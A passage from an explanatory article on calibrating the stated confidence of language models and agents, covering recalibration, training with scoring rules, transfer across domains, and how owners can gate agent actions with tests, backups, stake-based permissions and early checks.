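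where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)) and σ reverses the logit to give a probability again. Fitting the curve to the table gives w = 0.60 and b = −0.91. A stated confidence of 0.8 then becomes 0.48, and the agent has to state about 0.98 before its corrected confidence reaches 0.8.

The AUROC is 0.60 both before and after, because the correction keeps every pair of migrations in the same order. This limits how much the correction can improve a confidence gate. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, a success gains 1 point and a failure loses 4. The uncorrected agent carries out the 100 migrations at 0.9, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail, for a net loss of 100 points. The corrected agent asks about all 200 migrations and loses nothing. But it can't pick out the 100 of those 200 that would have worked, because the stated confidence doesn't contain that information.

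A correction can improve discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, only by changing the ranking of outputs by confidence. Using a separate correction for each domain, as in multicalibration, can change that ranking. For example, it can raise an agent's confidence in routine edits above its confidence in migrations. The ranking within each domain stays the same.

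Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found the same limit in a training experiment, reported in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence based on how consistent its answers were across repeated attempts. One version learned to state the raw consistency, and the other learned to state the share of answers that were right at that level of consistency. Converting consistency to accuracy lowered ECE by 27 points but made no measurable difference to AUROC.

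### Borrowing a correction from another domain

Recalibration needs known outcomes, ideally from the domain where the owner will use the model. An owner without them might borrow a correction from elsewhere. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) tested when this works, using five open models and three question sets: MMLU (academic subjects), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (short factual answers).

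The team measured confidence in several ways, including agreement among 20 sampled answers. They fitted a Platt curve on 30 percent of each set and applied it to the other 70 percent and to the other sets. A language model then rewrote each answer with hedging phrases that matched the corrected confidence. Three other models judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded, and the team compared those judgments with accuracy. The table shows how much the corrections based on agreement reduced the ECE of the judged confidence.

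| Correction fitted on | Overconfidence there | Reduction on SQuAD 2.0 | Reduction on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 18 points | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 33 points | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 33 points | 57% | 45% |

The models were equally overconfident on SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, and a correction from either worked about as well on the other. The correction from MMLU was too weak for both. The table omits results on MMLU itself because the published figures imply a different starting error for each correction, which means the results aren't comparable.

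Difficulty probably explains much of this. The models got 72 percent of the MMLU questions right, compared with 56 percent on SQuAD 2.0 and 49 percent on TruthfulQA, but their confidence stayed between 81 and 89 percent. If confidence falls too little as tasks get harder, a correction fitted on easy tasks will be too small for hard ones.

Yeh and colleagues conclude that a borrowed correction helps when both domains err in the same direction. It can even beat a correction fitted in the domain itself if the error there is too small to estimate reliably. But the models were overconfident on all three sets, so the study couldn't test what happens when the directions differ. In that case, a borrowed correction could increase the error. For example, Michael and colleagues' models were 12 points underconfident on reading passages, and lowering their confidence by 33 points would leave them 45 points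 underconfident. An owner with no outcomes from a new domain doesn't know whether its errors run in the same direction as those the correction was fitted to.

### Training with a scoring rule

Developers can also reward accurate confidence during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes its higher-scoring responses more likely. One reward that Wang and colleagues tested is

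reward = z − (c − z)²

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (c − p)²

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. Without z, the Brier term alone would give a perfect score to a model that gave nonsense answers with zero confidence.

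In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that Qwen3-8B still had a hard-easy pattern after training on math problems, although in theory this reward should remove any such pattern. The table shows four of their 16 benchmarks. The last column shows results with a stage of fine-tuning added before the reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Share correct | Direction of error | ECE | ECE with added fine-tuning |
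|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91% | underconfident | 8 | 4 |
| MinervaMath | 52% | overconfident | 23 | 12 |
| LiveBenchReasoning | 32% | overconfident | 29 | 8 |
| NQOpen (trivia) | 23% | overconfident | 52 | 31 |

Accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower. In the straight-line model, these differences give a slope of about 0.25, with a crossover near 82 percent accuracy. The crossover is close to that of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained participants, and the slope is even flatter.

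Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the habitual numbers. Reinforcement learning can only reward a number that the model tries. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states the number i, uᵢ the average reward for stating it, and J the model's average reward overall. The push toward that number in each round of training is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

If the right confidence for a hard problem is 0.3 but the model states 0.3 only once in a thousand tries, training pushes it toward 0.3 only slightly, however large the reward. Training mostly shifted the model among the high values it already used. That improved its average calibration, but its AUROC on the training problems did not rise.

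The added fine-tuning first gives the model practice using the whole confidence scale. For each training problem, the team sampled 50 responses and scored each one 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each response's target confidence was halfway between its own score and the share of the 50 that were right. If 30 of the 50 were right, the target was 0.8 for each right response and 0.3 for each wrong one, so the average target was still 0.6. The team then chose equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learned confidence from all of these examples but learned reasoning only from the correct ones.

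With this stage added, average ECE fell from 14 to 9 points on the math benchmarks and from 31 to 18 on the others. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on the math benchmarks and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the others. Accuracy was slightly higher in both groups. On LiveBenchReasoning, it rose by more than 10 points, which could account for about half of the improvement in calibration there.

The fine-tuning alone was not enough. On the easy math problems in GSM8K, it raised ECE from 3 to 31 points. The model got 95 percent of these problems right, so it must have become severely underconfident. Reinforcement learning afterward brought ECE back down to 3 points. Even after both stages, the model's ECE on NQOpen was 31 points, far too large for an owner to take its confidence at face value.

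Wang and colleagues also tested how much the improvement helps a gate. Using half of the questions, they looked for a confidence threshold at which they could be 95 percent sure that no more than 20 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. If no threshold qualified, the model had to decline every question. Outside math, this happened with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. With the added fine-tuning, the models could answer 17 to 23 percent of the questions. A model that ranked its answers perfectly could have answered 55 percent.

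### Whether trained confidence carries over

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on three sets of questions together, then tested it on new questions from those sets and on three sets left out of training.

| Test | In training? | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic) | yes | 61 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (math) | yes | 75 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
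| TriviaQA (trivia) | yes | 42 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | no | 23 | 18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | no | 33 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | no | 10 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Training nearly eliminated the calibration error in familiar domains but reduced it much less in medicine and law. On TruthfulQA the error grew. Discrimination improved everywhere, so some of what the model learned carried over, but an owner using the model in a new domain would still have to correct its confidence scores.

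The training carried over even less between stating confidence as a number and comparing confidence on two questions. A gate uses a number for each action, while an owner with time to check only one of two actions needs to know which is more likely to fail. Steyvers and colleagues trained some models to state numbers and others to make comparisons, and neither group improved at the other task. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks worked better than training it on either alone. For Llama 3.1 70B, joint training improved the numbers but made the comparisons slightly worse.

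In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudever offered an explanation for this uneven transfer. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, their chance of getting it right. On topics outside the training set, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. The team then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or only consistency, meaning how strongly a model favors one option, right or wrong.

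Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as the questions grew more distant from the training data. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on one set of arithmetic problems and tested on similar ones, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy. When it was trained on some medical specialties and tested on others, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

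A model can learn its accuracy on familiar topics from a record of its results, which Yax and colleagues compare to knowing a person as an outside observer. They compare consistency to introspection, which a model can do for any question. The models also learned the consistency signal earlier in training. All of them were small and answered without reasoning first, so larger models that reason may behave differently.

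### Errors a model makes every time

Consistency works as a substitute for accuracy when a model's mistakes vary. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Kalai are an easy case, because the disagreement reveals the guess. If a model has learned something false, it gives the same wrong answer each time. Yax and colleagues define consistency as

1 − H / ln(M)

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is zero when one option has all the probability and ln(M) when the options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives 97 percent to a wrong option and 1 percent to each of the other three. Its chance of being right is 1 percent, but its consistency is 0.88. If it gave the 97 percent to the right option, its consistency would be exactly the same.

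The trained models made this kind of mistake. Qwen3.5-9B was far too confident on many of the medical questions where it almost always chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the rate for random guessing, though its true accuracy on many questions was much lower. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model may be unable to detect such errors from its internal signals, because a firm false belief can produce the same signal as a firm true one.

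When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, more samples don't reveal the error, because they only measure the model's preference for that answer more precisely. In Meyer and colleagues' small study, three further samples all agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Recalibration can't separate these errors from correct unanimous answers either. If 85 of every 100 unanimous answers are right, it will lower the confidence in all 100 to 0.85, including the 85 correct ones.

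This may also contribute to a hard-easy pattern in unfamiliar domains. Yax and colleagues point out that consistency is a better guide to accuracy in more competent models. Where a model is weak, more of its consistent answers are wrong, so confidence based on consistency will be too high in the domains where an owner most needs a warning.

### Agents trained on final outcomes

Training can use the result of an agent's whole task instead of a single answer. In October 2026, Hathidara reported training a 7-billion-parameter agent this way in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent attempted each task six times and estimated at every step how likely the attempt was to succeed. The reward used the Brier score to compare each estimate with the attempt's final result, and included a smaller term that discouraged the agent from clustering its estimates.

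Over all steps, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in four versions of the training. Much of this drop came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. A constant forecast of 5.7 percent would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. Training lowered the agent's Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, so even the best version was only modestly better than the constant forecast.

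The agent learned something beyond the base rate. After training, the AUROC of its confidence over the first three steps of an attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of early steps where the agent was most confident, 49 percent led to success before training and between 56 and 66 percent did afterward, though its overall success rate hardly changed.

In ALFWorld, training mainly taught the agent to recognize sooner which tasks it would fail. It did not clearly improve the agent's ability to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. At the first step, the agent's AUROC across tasks rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, but it still distinguished attempts at the same task no better than chance.

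Results were more encouraging in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where training raised the AUROC for comparing attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three steps. The gain disappeared over the full attempt. The estimates are imprecise in both environments because few tasks had both successes and failures.

Knowing which tasks will fail helps an owner decide what to delegate, but it doesn't help the owner judge a finished migration script. If an agent succeeds at half of its migrations, a well-calibrated estimate for the task is 50 percent whether or not this script works.

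### When outcomes are scarce

All of these repairs use known outcomes, which are hardest to get where confidence is least reliable. New kinds of work have no past outcomes, hard tasks have few successes, and results in some fields, such as law, may take years to arrive.

A calculation shows how much evidence high stakes require. Suppose an owner wants to be 95 percent sure that an agent's success rate is above t, the threshold for acting alone. An agent that hasn't failed yet needs n successes, where tⁿ is below 0.05. In the table, a success is worth 1 and deferring is worth 0.

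| Cost of a failure | Threshold | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 14 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 299 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 2,995 |

The owner needs about three successes for each unit of possible loss. An agent that performs one migration a week would take almost six years to reach 299 successes, and the owner would probably have switched to a new model long before then. The calculation also assumes that future migrations are no harder than past ones. Safeguards that don't depend on the agent's confidence can shorten this wait.

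A test adds information about the particular attempt, which trained confidence mostly failed to do. Suppose half of all migrations work, and a trial run on a copy of the database passes every good script and one bad script in ten. The chance that a script works if it passes is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

This is above the threshold of 0.8. Running only the scripts that pass yields an average gain of 0.5 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.30 per migration. A gate based only on the overall success rate would have required asking about every migration, for a gain of zero. These figures leave out the resources needed to run the tests.

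If the test passed more than a quarter of the bad scripts, though, the owner would do better to keep asking. An agent that writes its own tests may build the same misunderstanding into both the script and the test, much as repeated samples can all give the same wrong answer. The owner can estimate how many bad scripts get through by planting faults, without waiting for real failures. Planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones, so the estimate is likely to be too low.

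Making actions reversible reduces the loss from a failure. If restoring a backup cuts that loss from 4 to 0.25, the confidence threshold for acting alone falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and migrations that work half the time become worth attempting. Those attempts also produce the outcome data that recalibration needs. But someone has to notice the failure while the backup is still useful. If one failure in five goes unnoticed and causes the full loss of 4, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, and the threshold rises to 0.5. Slow feedback therefore weakens this safeguard too, as do incomplete backups.

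When an owner can't estimate an agent's chance of success at all, limits based on stakes cap the damage. The owner can start with actions where a failure would do little harm and allow higher-stakes ones as the agent's record grows, using the table as a rough guide. These limits work best as permissions that the agent can't change. Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for the test copy, so an instruction to ask before touching production might not have stopped it, but a password that worked only on the test copy would have.

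Limiting how much an agent can do before someone checks its work is useful against errors that it repeats. Suppose an agent has to clean up 10,000 customer records and has misunderstood a rule that affects one record in ten. If it stops after 20 records so that someone can check them, the batch has an 88 percent chance of containing at least one of the errors, and at most 20 records need repair.

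Some work offers little chance to test an action, undo it, or find out soon whether it was right. A lawyer can't try out a court filing on a copy of the court, may be unable to withdraw it, and may wait years for the ruling. An agent can still draft the filing, but a lawyer who knows the subject should check it and decide whether to file it, however confident the agent is.
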